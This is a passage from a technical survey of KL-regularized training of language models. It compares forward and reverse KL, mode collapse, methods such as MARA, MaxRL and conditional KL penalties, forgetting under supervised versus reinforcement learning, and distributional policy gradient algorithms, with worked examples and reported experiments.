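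The exponential effect of small reward gaps is a defect on almost any view, because noise in the reward can make the model almost certain to choose one output over another. When rewards are equal, the model keeps the base model's proportions, which is what the filtered target is meant to do among acceptable outputs. This is a fault only under the stricter standard that GX-Chen and colleagues adopt, that every high-reward output should have a high probability.

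### Reversing the penalty

Some researchers have replaced the usual penalty by β·KL(a‖π), hoping to preserve more variety. This is a forward KL towards the base model, which is not the same as forward KL to a target. To find its optimum, maximize E_π[r] − β·KL(a‖π) over all distributions. For each output, the derivative with respect to π(y) must equal the same constant λ:

r(y) + β·a(y)/π(y) = λ, so p(y) = β·a(y) / (λ − r(y))

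Here λ is the one number above the highest reward for which the probabilities sum to 1. For the model with 5% correct answers, the two penalties lead to different shares of correct answers:

| β | Usual penalty, β·KL(π‖a) | Reversed penalty, β·KL(a‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 54.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 99.1% |

For small β, the share of incorrect answers falls roughly in proportion to β under the reversed penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the usual one. Small reward gaps therefore have a milder effect under the reversed penalty. Outputs with equal rewards still have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, β/(λ − r), so the ratio of A to B remains 4 to 1.

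The reversed penalty, KL(a‖π), averages over the base model's outputs, so it adds almost no penalty for raising the probability of a text that the base model hardly ever writes. The optimum can even give positive probability to a text that the base model never writes, if that text has a higher reward than every text the base model can write.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases such as a constant reward, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of KL(h‖π) for any fixed distribution h. Minimizing forward KL to the tilted target would mean maximum likelihood training on samples from that target, whereas the reversed-penalty objective averages the reward over the policy's own samples, so findings about forward KL may not apply to it. They add that some systems may use this penalty by accident. For example, GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for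 language models, may have estimated it when its designers intended the usual one.

### Anchoring the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the target through the reward. In mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the designer sets a threshold τ for a good output. In each batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the good output with the highest probability under the base model. Rewards below τ stay as they are, and every good output y gets the reward

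r̄(y) = r(z) + β·log(a(z)/a(y))

Good outputs that are rarer under the base model get a larger bonus. Inserting r̄ into the formula for the tilted target cancels a(y) and gives every good output the same weight, a(z)·exp(r(z)/β). In the example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1 + 0.1·ln 4 ≈ 1.14. This makes A and B equally probable in the target.

An entropy bonus of strength η would also narrow the gap, since it raises the base model's probabilities to the power β/(β + η). With η = β, the ratio of A to B falls from 4 to 2. However, the bonus also flattens the distribution over bad outputs, which MARA leaves close to the base model's.

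Unlike the filtered target, MARA discards the base model's probabilities, which favor natural text, among outputs above the threshold. A barely coherent text that passes therefore has the same weight as a fluent one, and the reward has to detect every fault by itself. MARA also gives equal weight to each text rather than each idea, so an answer with a thousand acceptable phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an answer with only one.

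GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid answer. Under ordinary training, with several values of β and several seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and were just as accurate. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more probable answer under the base model. The target cannot explain runs that settled on 2, because its ratio of 1s to 2s is the same for every seed, so something in training must have moved those runs away from their target.

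In the second task, the chatbot Qwen3-1.7B answered open-ended requests, with one reward model used for training and another for testing. The table compares MARA with GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO. The last column shows the number of distinct answers among ten samples.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
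| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of answers, so only the version with the reversed penalty clearly differs from the others. All the trained models, including both MARA versions, scored below the untrained one on a measure of difference in meaning.

In the third task, a model generated drug-like molecules using at most 10,000 reward evaluations. MARA raised the number of distinct molecules above a quality threshold from 6,569 to 6,834 in one setting and from 1,614 to 1,796 in a stricter one. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between seeds, and broader measures of chemical variety did not improve consistently. Overall, the number task confirmed the theory under simple conditions, but the two realistic tasks showed at most modest gains.

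### Targets that move during training

The targets so far stay fixed while the policy changes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study targets built from the current policy. For a reward of 0 or 1, let ρ be the policy's accuracy on a prompt, and let π⁺ be the policy restricted to its correct answers, so that π⁺ = π/ρ on these answers and 0 elsewhere. The ratio π⁺/π is 1/ρ for every correct answer, which gives

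KL(π⁺‖π) = −log ρ

Minimizing the forward KL to the policy's own correct answers is therefore the same as maximizing the logarithm of its accuracy, ρ. This is the limiting objective of MaxRL, a method that Tajwar and colleagues derived from maximum likelihood. Its gradient is ∇ρ/ρ, while that of ordinary reward maximization is ∇ρ. The two gradients have the same direction on a single prompt, but across prompts MaxRL weights each question by 1/ρ, which is 100 at 1% accuracy and 2 at 50%. Practical versions replace 1/ρ with (1 − (1 − ρ)^K)/ρ, where the numerator is pass@K, the probability that at least one of K samples is correct. K = 1 gives ordinary reward maximization, and K = 10 reduces the weight of the 1% question to about 9.6.

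In the ideal case, this target doesn't move. Huang and colleagues show that the best single update, for a given penalty on leaving the current policy, multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. Their proportions then stay as they were in the base model, and training that consists of such updates leads to the base model's filtered target, a⁺. Real updates can change the proportions, and a decomposition of the forward KL shows what MaxRL omits:

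KL(a⁺‖π) = KL(a⁺‖π⁺) − log ρ

Matching the filtered target directly would minimize both terms. MaxRL minimizes only the second, so nothing restores the original mix of correct answers once it has drifted. A policy that always writes A has an accuracy of 1, so it is optimal for MaxRL even though it never writes B.

Random error can cause such drift, by a process that Huang and colleagues call variance accumulation. They start with a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with every sample counted as correct. Each update changes the model, even though the average update is zero. Suppose the model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and an update moves the split by 10 percentage points in a random direction. The average split is still 50–50, but the actual split is now 60–40 or 40–60, and either way entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. The next update starts from the new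 split, so the drops in entropy add up.

They prove that the expected entropy cannot increase in such a step if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. A neural network is not guaranteed to satisfy that condition. The theorem also covers only self-training, and the evidence for reinforcement learning is experimental. Techniques that reduce gradient variance slowed the loss of entropy, and the final training reward was similar. This mechanism could also explain why some runs in the number task might settle on the less probable answer.

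Falling entropy does not by itself prove that correct answers have become less varied. Huang and colleagues split the total as

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ·H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ)·H(π⁻)

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong and π⁻ is the policy restricted to wrong answers. In their experiments, the wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of the correct ones. If the two values were 60 and 20 nats, raising the accuracy from 20% to 80% would cut the total from 52.5 to 28.5 nats without any change in the variety of correct answers.

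To control the part that matters, they propose a conditional KL penalty, β·KL(π⁺‖a⁺), which applies only to changes in the mix of correct answers. The estimate takes log(π/a) for each correct sample in a group and subtracts the group's average over correct samples. Suppose a group's two correct answers have become 20 times and 5 times as probable as under the base model. The usual penalty subtracts 3.00·β and 1.61·β from their rewards. The conditional penalty subtracts 0.69·β from the first reward and adds 0.69·β to the second. It does not affect the rewards of wrong answers, and it has no effect in a group with fewer than two correct answers.

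This penalty removes the conflict between accuracy and β in the first example. A distribution's accuracy can change without changing its mix of correct answers, so for every positive β the optimum has an accuracy of 1 and the base model's mix. This optimum is the filtered target. With the usual penalty, the optimum approaches that target only as β goes to 0. Some conflict remains in a network because the same parameters affect both accuracy and the mix.

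Huang and colleagues compared the penalties by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO. The conditional penalty at strength 1 preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as the usual penalty at strength 0.3, and gave higher accuracy throughout 20 passes over the data. Training without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on much harder ones. Their listed settings use one seed and one small model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

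## What the direction of the divergence changes

Many researchers blame collapse on the direction of the divergence, though a narrow target or sampling noise can cause it. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), is usually called mass-covering because it heavily penalizes a policy for missing any part of the target. Reward maximization with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, KL(π‖p), which is mode-seeking because it heavily penalizes a policy for putting probability where the target has little. A mode here is a group of similar outputs with a substantial share of the probability, such as all solutions to a problem that use the same method.

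### The cost of dropping a mode

Suppose that one mode holds 10% of the target and that the policy gives it a share s. If the policy has the right proportions within the mode and among all other outputs, the divergences depend only on s:

KL(p‖π) = 0.1·ln(0.1/s) + 0.9·ln(0.9/(1 − s))

KL(π‖p) = s·ln(s/0.1) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/0.9)

Wrong proportions can only add to these values.

| Share of the mode under the policy | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
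|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.071 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.100 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| One in a million | 1.06 | 0.105 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.105 |

Each further tenfold cut in the probability of the missing texts adds about 0.1·ln 10 ≈ 0.23 nats to the forward KL, which grows without limit. The reverse KL levels off at ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats because it averages over the policy's own outputs, which no longer include the missing texts. The 0.105 nats arise because each of the other outputs is now 11% too probable.

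*TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models (generative models used mainly for images), goes further and claims that reverse KL lets a policy collapse to a single mode without penalty. That is too strong, because the penalty is small only when the policy drops a small part of the target. A policy that keeps only a mode with share w has a reverse KL of at least ln(1/w), which is 0.105 nats for the 90% group but 2.30 nats for the 10% mode.

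*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee diversity, since it implies that no mode's share can fall short of its target by more than √(KL(p‖π)/2). The same bound holds with KL(π‖p), so it doesn't favour either direction. It is also loose, because at a forward KL of 0.02 nats it would allow a 10% mode to vanish, while the formula above keeps that mode at about 5% or more.

### A model that cannot represent the target

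Let the target give the strings AA and BB a probability of one half each. The model has to draw its two letters independently, with the same probability s of an A each time. It writes AA with probability s², BB with probability (1 − s)², and one of the invalid strings AB and BA with probability 2s(1 − s). The forward KL is

0.5·ln(0.5/s²) + 0.5·ln(0.5/(1 − s)²) = −ln 2 − ln s − ln(1 − s)

The forward KL is smallest at s = 1/2, where half of the outputs are invalid. The reverse KL is infinite for every s strictly between 0 and 1, because the policy then sometimes produces AB, which has zero probability under the target. It is smallest when the policy always produces AA or always produces BB.

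| Policy | Valid outputs | Valid strings it can produce | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1/2 | 50% | AA and BB | ln 2 | infinite |
| s = 1 | 100% | AA | infinite | ln 2 |

Both divergences have the same minimum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so which policy is better depends on how we use it. If we can check outputs, we can discard AB and BA from the first policy's samples and recover the exact target, which takes two draws per valid string on average. Filtering can't add BB to a policy that only produces AA. Without a checker, though, a user of the first policy gets an invalid string half of the time.

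Invalid outputs can also be dangerous. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers an expert who steers around a tree, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner that minimizes forward KL may assign probability to both routes and to the space between them, where the tree is. A learner that minimizes reverse KL always takes the same side, and which side it takes depends partly on where training started.

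The infinities come from the target's zeros, but the difference between forward and reverse KL doesn't depend on them. If the target gave AB and BA a probability of 0.5% each, a model fitted with forward KL would still produce invalid outputs 50% of the time, and one fitted with reverse KL about 2% of the time.

A restricted model also changes the effect of β in reward maximization. Suppose the base model is the policy with s = 1/2, and valid strings get a reward of 1. The reward-tilted target gives AA and BB equal probability at every β, with 48% each at β = 0.3. For β of 0.5 or more, the best policy the model can represent is the base model. Below 0.5, the best policy favours one letter. A single string makes up 91% of its outputs at β = 0.3 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. Minimizing forward KL to the same targets gives s = 1/2 at every β.

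*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this with an identity for two policies π and π′ whose accuracies are μ and μ′:

KL(π‖p) − KL(π′‖p) = KL(π‖a) − KL(π′‖a) − (μ − μ′)/β

The policy that always writes AA is 2·ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats from the base model and raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. It therefore has a lower reverse KL than the base model when 0.5/β exceeds 1.39, that is, when β is below 0.36. As β shrinks, the accuracy term outweighs any difference in distance from the base model. If the model cannot represent the filtered target, a narrow but accurate policy then has a lower reverse KL than a broad one that makes errors. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction about language models.

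### When the model can represent the target

An ordinary language model can fit the AA and BB example exactly, since it conditions the second letter on the first. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so if some setting of the parameters reproduces the target, the two directions have the same optimum. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) concludes that any difference must come from limited capacity or from optimization. Optimization here includes the effects of finite samples and of stopping training early.

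This weakens a common explanation of collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that GRPO and related methods are prone to it because they minimize reverse KL. A base model that already solves a problem in several ways can represent all of them, and if the target also gives probability to all of them, a policy that uses only one is not optimal under either direction of KL. The target may itself be concentrated, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but then a perfect forward-KL fit would be concentrated too.

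The direction can still affect the path of training. In the example with the 10% mode, let the policy's parameter be the log-odds of s. The derivative of the forward KL is then s − 0.1, and that of the reverse KL is

s·(1 − s)·(ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(0.1/0.9))

At s = 0.1%, the gradient pushing the share back up has magnitude 0.099 under forward KL and 0.0047 under reverse KL, a ratio of 21. At one in a million, the ratio is about 8,600. Under reverse KL, a policy that has almost lost a mode may therefore recover too slowly to regain it before training ends. This is consistent with the blog post, which reports, without giving figures, that reinforcement learning tended to collapse to one mode even when the target resembled those used in pretraining, and that reverse KL improved while forward KL got worse.

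These gradients are exact, but in practice training estimates them from samples. If the samples come from the policy and s is 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 misses the mode 37% of the time. When a text from the mode does appear, the forward-KL estimate gives it a weight of p/π = 100. If s is one in a million, 99.9% of batches miss the mode, and a text from it has a weight of 100,000. If the policy never samples the mode, neither estimate contains any direct signal to restore it. The forward-KL formula gives an infinite penalty for missing the mode, but the gradient estimate doesn't include that penalty, so forward KL protects the mode only if another source supplies samples from it.

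Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) analyse this failure for reverse KL in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* and call it "old-mode starvation". They propose mixing a fraction λ of stored examples of the mode into each batch and correcting for the change with importance weights. If the mode has 1% of the policy's probability, a batch of 64 samples from the policy misses it 53% of the time. Setting λ to 5% reduces this to 2%, and no weight exceeds 1/(1 − λ) ≈ 1.05. The method requires examples of the mode, so it can preserve known behaviour but cannot discover new behaviour.

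The available samples also help explain why different fields use different directions. In pretraining, people have texts from the target but no formula for its probabilities. The blog post shows that forward KL is then the only possible choice within a large family, the f-divergences, which average some convex function f of t = p/π over the policy's outputs. The gradient of such a divergence can be rewritten as an average over target samples of

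(f(t)/t − f′(t))·∇log π

We can compute this without knowing p only if the first factor is constant, which requires f(t) = t·ln t, up to scaling and terms that don't affect the gradient. That function gives forward KL. In reinforcement learning, we instead have a formula for the target up to the constant Z, and samples only from the policy, which suits reverse KL. Distribution matching also starts from a formula without samples from the target, so minimizing forward KL takes extra work.

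### Why supervised training forgets more

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example answers. Its loss, the cross-entropy, equals KL(p‖π) plus the entropy of p, where p is the distribution the examples come from and π is the policy. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so supervised training minimizes forward KL. If forward KL preserves modes, supervised training should preserve old abilities better than reinforcement learning does.

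Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, which also included mathematics and safety tests. The supervised examples were correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and the reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the gain followed by the drop, in percentage points.

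| Model and task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

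The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference, because GRPO without it had a similar trade-off, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Both reinforcement learning methods use on-policy data, meaning samples from the current policy.

The apparent contradiction comes from a difference in targets. Forward KL preserves the modes of its target, but a set of examples for a new task doesn't include the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the old behaviour is then lost for a policy with two modes, an old one with share w and a new one with share 1 − w. Both modes already have exactly the right shape, and only w can change. If the modes don't overlap, the forward KL on new data is −ln(1 − w), which falls from 1.39 nats at w = 0.75 to 0 at w = 0. The optimum is therefore w = 0, where the old mode is gone. If the modes overlap, the formula changes but the optimum doesn't.

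For reverse KL they prove that the optimum keeps the old mode. They also show that training hardly disturbs the shape of an old mode that is already correct: for Gaussian modes a distance of δ standard deviations apart, the bound on the disturbance shrinks roughly like exp(−δ²/8). But this analysis uses a target in which the old mode has a share α. If we hold the target fixed, the optimal w is the same in both directions:

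| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | w = 0 | w = 0 |
| Old behaviour with share α | w = α | w = α |

Their replay result confirms the forward-KL entry in the bottom row, because mixing a fraction λ of old samples into the supervised data moves the optimum to w = λ. The reverse-KL entry in the top row follows from the definition, since the divergence is zero only at w = 0 and, without overlap, infinite everywhere else. The theory therefore shows that the choice of target can cause forgetting, but it does not show that reverse KL is safer for a given target.

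The simulations by Chen and colleagues show the same asymmetry. Their target combined an old and a new Gaussian, but the forward-KL samples came only from the new one. A single-Gaussian policy's overlap with the old mode fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. With two Gaussians in the policy, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while the old mode stayed largely intact under reverse KL. The policy began to forget the old mode under reverse KL too when the new mode was far from anything the policy produced.

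In a language model, old and new tasks usually have different prompts, and neither training method specifies a target for the old prompts. Training on the new tasks damages the old abilities because the tasks share parameters. The two-mode theory is only an analogy for this, so we need evidence about what predicts the damage in practice.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its policy from the base model on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success, with no KL penalty. Because a learning rate can favour either learning or retention, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved.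 Reinforcement learning left scores on earlier benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised training improved performance on the new task but lowered those scores, and in mathematics they fell sharply even when the gains were small.

They also trained a small network, which they could run to convergence, to recognize images of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even digit was a correct label for an image of any even digit. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. A quadratic function of KL(a‖π), measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods. KL(π‖a) explained 93%, and the measures of weight change they tried explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL(a‖π) explained 71%.

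The digit experiment also changed the target while keeping forward KL. One supervised run labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. If the base model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20% when shown an even digit, it is already always correct, yet always answering 0 is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats away from it. Another run drew its labels from the filtered target, which is the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model. This run forgot less than reinforcement learning. Supervised training, which uses forward KL, therefore produced the best trade-off in the experiment once it had a suitable target.

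Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the effect of on-policy data separately from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. On the chemistry task, sampling from the policy and training only on its correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from another model's right and wrong answers caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. As with MaxRL, each policy gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1 reduces the forward KL, KL(π⁺‖π), where π⁺ is the policy's distribution over its own correct answers. The reinforcement learning in this comparison therefore also fits a target with forward KL at each step, and that target is close to the current policy.

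Chen and colleagues also trained models on the initial model's own correct answers, which are samples from the filtered target. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. This seems to conflict with the account above, but the trained policy was far from its target. Its estimated KL(a‖π) was 39.3 nats, whereas raising accuracy from 40% to 55%, for example, requires only about 0.05 nats if only the weights of right and wrong answers change. The likely causes are the small sample (at most five answers per prompt) and the high learning rate. In their tests, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy.

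They also dispute how well distance predicts forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation between KL(a‖π) and the drop was only 0.52. Pooling the tasks probably lowers this figure, since supervised training on Countdown produced divergences of around 800 nats or more, with drops no larger than some of those at 40 nats on MMLU. But even within a task, greater distance did not always mean more forgetting. On MMLU, for both models, training on the larger model's answers moved the policy farther than training on its own initial answers, yet caused less forgetting.

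Training on fresh samples helped more reliably. Chen and colleagues generated new answers from the current policy at the start of each pass over the data and trained on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of those given ordinary supervised training, and they showed little or no forgetting.

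## Training the model with distributional policy gradients

Minimizing forward KL means learning from a target distribution that we cannot sample from, although we can score outputs under it. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) therefore samples outputs from another distribution and weights them to correct for the difference.

### From forward KL to an update

With a single target, x drops out and the divergence splits into two sums:

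KL(p‖π) = Σ_y p(y) log p(y) − Σ_y p(y) log π(y)

Only the second sum contains the policy, so the gradient with respect to its parameters θ is

∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ_y p(y)·∇log π(y) = −E_{y∼p}[∇log π(y)]

If we had samples from p, following this gradient would be ordinary supervised training on them, which Parshakova and colleagues call distillation. Since we don't, we multiply and divide each term by the output's probability under a proposal q:

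∇KL(p‖π) = −E_{y∼q}[(p(y)/q(y))·∇log π(y)] = −(1/Z)·E_{y∼q}[(P(y)/q(y))·∇log π(y)]

This step is importance sampling, which is exact for any proposal that gives positive probability to every output the target can produce. With a single target we can leave out the constant factor 1/Z, but with many prompts we have to keep 1/Z(x).

Each update draws texts from the proposal q, computes P/q for each finished text, and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to that weight. For the "amazing" filter with the base model as the proposal, P/q is 1 for texts that contain the word and 0 for all others. The policy then learns from about one sample in a thousand, so the choice of proposal matters a lot.

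### Choosing the proposal

The obvious choice is the current policy, q = π, which makes the method on-policy. Parshakova and colleagues tried this first and found that training had difficulty converging. They suspected the constantly changing sampling distribution, which also destabilizes ordinary reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO limits how fast the policy can change for this reason.

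Their off-policy version keeps q fixed over many updates and replaces it with the current policy only when the policy gives held-out texts a higher probability than q does. This version worked much better, and they used it in all the experiments they reported. In their toy problem they could also sample from the target, so they compared this version with distillation. The cross-entropy on test strings was between 0.4% and 1.9% higher with DPG, and the motif appeared 2% to 25% more often. In that setting, learning from weighted samples worked almost as well as learning from true samples.

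Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out texts, since their target came from constraints instead of data. They estimated the forward KL itself, using the samples from q:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z)·E_{y∼q}[(P(y)/q(y))·log(P(y)/π(y))]

This follows from writing log(p/π) as log(P/π) − log Z and averaging over p with importance weights. Their algorithm, KL-adaptive DPG, replaces q whenever the policy has a lower estimated divergence than q does:

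```
input: energy-based model P, base model a
π ← a,  q ← a
repeat
    draw outputs y₁, …, y_N from q
    θ ← θ + (η/N) · Σⱼ (P(yⱼ)/q(yⱼ)) · ∇log π(yⱼ)
    if the estimate of KL(p‖π) is below that of KL(p‖q)
        q ← π
return π
```

Here η is the learning rate. Replacing q after every update would give the on-policy version.

The comparison in the last step doesn't require Z. Subtracting one divergence from the other gives

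KL(p‖π) − KL(p‖q) = (1/Z)·E_{y∼q}[(P(y)/q(y))·log(q(y)/π(y))]

Since Z is positive, the sign depends only on the average, which we can compute from the samples. For a filter with q = a, the policy replaces the base model if the texts that pass have a higher average log-probability under the policy than under the base model.

If 10% of the policy's texts contain "amazing" when it becomes the new proposal, one sample in ten passes the filter, compared with one in a thousand before, and a typical passing text has a weight p/q of 10 instead of 1,000. Khalifa and colleagues report from an ablation that the adaptive step speeds up convergence and that the method is effective for rare events. However, the test can miss a loss of texts that q rarely produces, because its estimates use samples from q.

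### A reward that training doesn't maximize

With q = π, the update has the same form as REINFORCE with a reward of P/π:

E_{y∼π}[(P(y)/π(y))·∇log π(y)]

It would be natural to conclude that DPG maximizes the average of this reward. But that average is

E_{y∼π}[P(y)/π(y)] = Σ_y π(y)·P(y)/π(y) = Σ_y P(y) = Z

The average is Z for every policy that gives all outputs some probability, as standard language models do. There is nothing to maximize.

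The confusion arises because the REINFORCE identity assumes a reward that does not depend on the policy's parameters. For a reward R_θ that does, the product rule gives two terms:

∇E_{y∼π}[R_θ(y)] = E_{y∼π}[∇R_θ(y)] + E_{y∼π}[R_θ(y)·∇log π(y)]

Korbak and colleagues call the first term the reward-gradient term and the second the policy-gradient term. For R_θ = P/π, the gradient of the reward is −(P/π)·∇log π. The first term is therefore the negative of the second, and they add up to zero, as they must because the average reward is constant. DPG uses only the second term, so code that implements it must treat P/π as fixed when computing the gradient.

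With a KL penalty, by contrast, the reward-gradient term is zero, so ordinary policy gradient training really does maximize the penalized reward.

When Khalifa and colleagues used P itself as the reward, the policy collapsed and they got the same sentence 10,000 times. Dividing by π prevents this because an output's weight, P/π, shrinks as the output becomes more common under the policy. When the policy equals the target, P/π equals Z for every output, so the expected gradient is Z·E_π[∇log π] = 0.

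### Subtracting Z

The same fact lets us subtract a constant from every weight without changing the expected gradient. Reinforcement learning calls such a constant a baseline and often uses the average reward, because centring the rewards tends to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Korbak and colleagues carried the idea over to DPG, where the average reward is exactly Z. The weight becomes P/π − Z, or, after division by Z,

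p(y)/π(y) − 1

If 1% of base-model outputs pass a filter, then Z = 0.01. When training starts with π = a, a valid output is 100 times as probable under the target as under the policy, so its weight is 100 − 1 = 99. An invalid output has zero probability under the target, so its weight is 0 − 1 = −1. The average weight is 0.01·99 − 0.99·1 = 0. Without the baseline, the weights would be 100 and 0, and invalid samples would have no effect on the update.

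The weights also correct the proportions among valid outputs. If the target gives two correct texts, A and B, probabilities of 80% and 20%, but the policy has drifted to 95% and 5%, then A has a weight of 0.80/0.95 − 1 ≈ −0.16 and B has a weight of 0.20/0.05 − 1 = 3, so training moves probability back to B. A reward of 1 for each correct text would not correct the drift, because both texts would score the average.

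The baseline removes a larger share of the noise as the policy approaches the target. If gradients for different outputs have similar lengths, the noise grows with the mean squared weight. Suppose valid outputs make up a share s of the policy's samples and have the right proportions among themselves. Each valid output then has p/π = 1/s, so the mean squared weight is 1/s without the baseline and 1/s − 1 with it. The baseline thus removes a fraction s of the total, which is 1% at the start of the example, half when s = 50%, and all of it once the policy matches the target. Without the baseline, every sample would still push a perfectly trained policy with weight 1, and these pushes would cancel only on average.

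If the samples come from a separate proposal q, subtracting a constant baseline would bias the gradient, because the average of ∇log π over q is generally not zero. The baseline then needs its own importance weight, Z·π/q, which makes the full weight (p − π)/q after division by Z. The baseline can matter even more here than in the on-policy case. If the policy has reached the target but q is still the base model, the baseline makes every weight zero, whereas valid samples would otherwise keep their weight of 100.

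Z is also convenient to estimate because it stays the same throughout training, whereas a reinforcement learning baseline depends on the policy and goes out of date after each update. The average of P/q over each batch is an unbiased estimate of Z, and we can average these estimates over the whole run. Go and colleagues do this with samples from successive policies.

The centred weights also measure progress, because their average absolute value is twice the total variation distance between p and π. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and π give to the same set of outputs. In the example with Z = 0.01, the average absolute value is 0.01·99 + 0.99·1 = 1.98, so the distance is 0.99. This equals the difference between the probability of valid outputs under the target, which is 1, and under the policy, which is 0.01.

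### What the baseline changed in practice

Korbak and colleagues added the baseline to KL-adaptive DPG and named the result GDC++, after Khalifa and colleagues' generation with distributional control (GDC). They tested it on ten tasks with the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters.

The baseline's clearest benefit came with small batches, meaning fewer samples per update. The "amazing" task was tested with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 samples. With batches of 256, GDC++ needed 1 million samples before half of its outputs contained the word, compared with 4 million with batches of 2,048. The version without a baseline never reached 50% with batches of 256. The benefit was also largest for small batches in a second task, which required each of four topics to appear in 25% of biographies.

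The fourfold saving in samples came from using smaller batches, which the baseline made usable. With the baseline, small batches took about 3,900 updates to reach 50% and large batches took about 1,950, so using eight times as many samples per update only halved the number of updates.

Korbak and colleagues also measured the noise directly on two tasks with three seeds each. The baseline made both the gradient and the weights vary less, and the average absolute weight fell during training as the policy approached the target. These are small experiments on an old model, but the mechanism behind the results doesn't depend on the model's size.

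### Filtering once and training on the result

A common and much simpler recipe is rejection-sampling fine-tuning: sample answers from the base model, discard the wrong ones, and train on the rest with the usual supervised loss. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that it is a special case of DPG. With the filtered target P = a·b and the proposal q = a, the weight P/q equals b, and the gradient becomes

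∇KL(p‖π) = −(1/Z)·E_{y∼a}[b(y)·∇log π(y)]

Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, which is the same as filtering out the wrong answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore minimizes forward KL to the same target as DPG.

Kruszewski and colleagues point out two differences between the recipe and DPG. First, the recipe samples only from the base model, so it wastes most of its samples when problems are hard. DPG can sample from a policy that improves during training, so more of its samples pass the filter. Second, the recipe trains repeatedly on a fixed pool of answers and can overfit to it, while DPG keeps drawing new ones.

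With many prompts, a third difference is that pooling all accepted answers drops the factor 1/Z(x), so easy prompts dominate the training data. Keeping the same number of correct answers for every prompt would give each prompt equal weight.

Repeating the recipe with samples from the current policy requires giving each correct answer the importance weight a/π. Without this weight, the model trains towards its own correct answers, as in MaxRL, and nothing brings B back to 20%.

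### The same loop with other divergences

Go and colleagues generalized DPG to the whole family of f-divergences, which they write as averages over the target:

D_f(π‖p) = Σ_y p(y)·f(π(y)/p(y))

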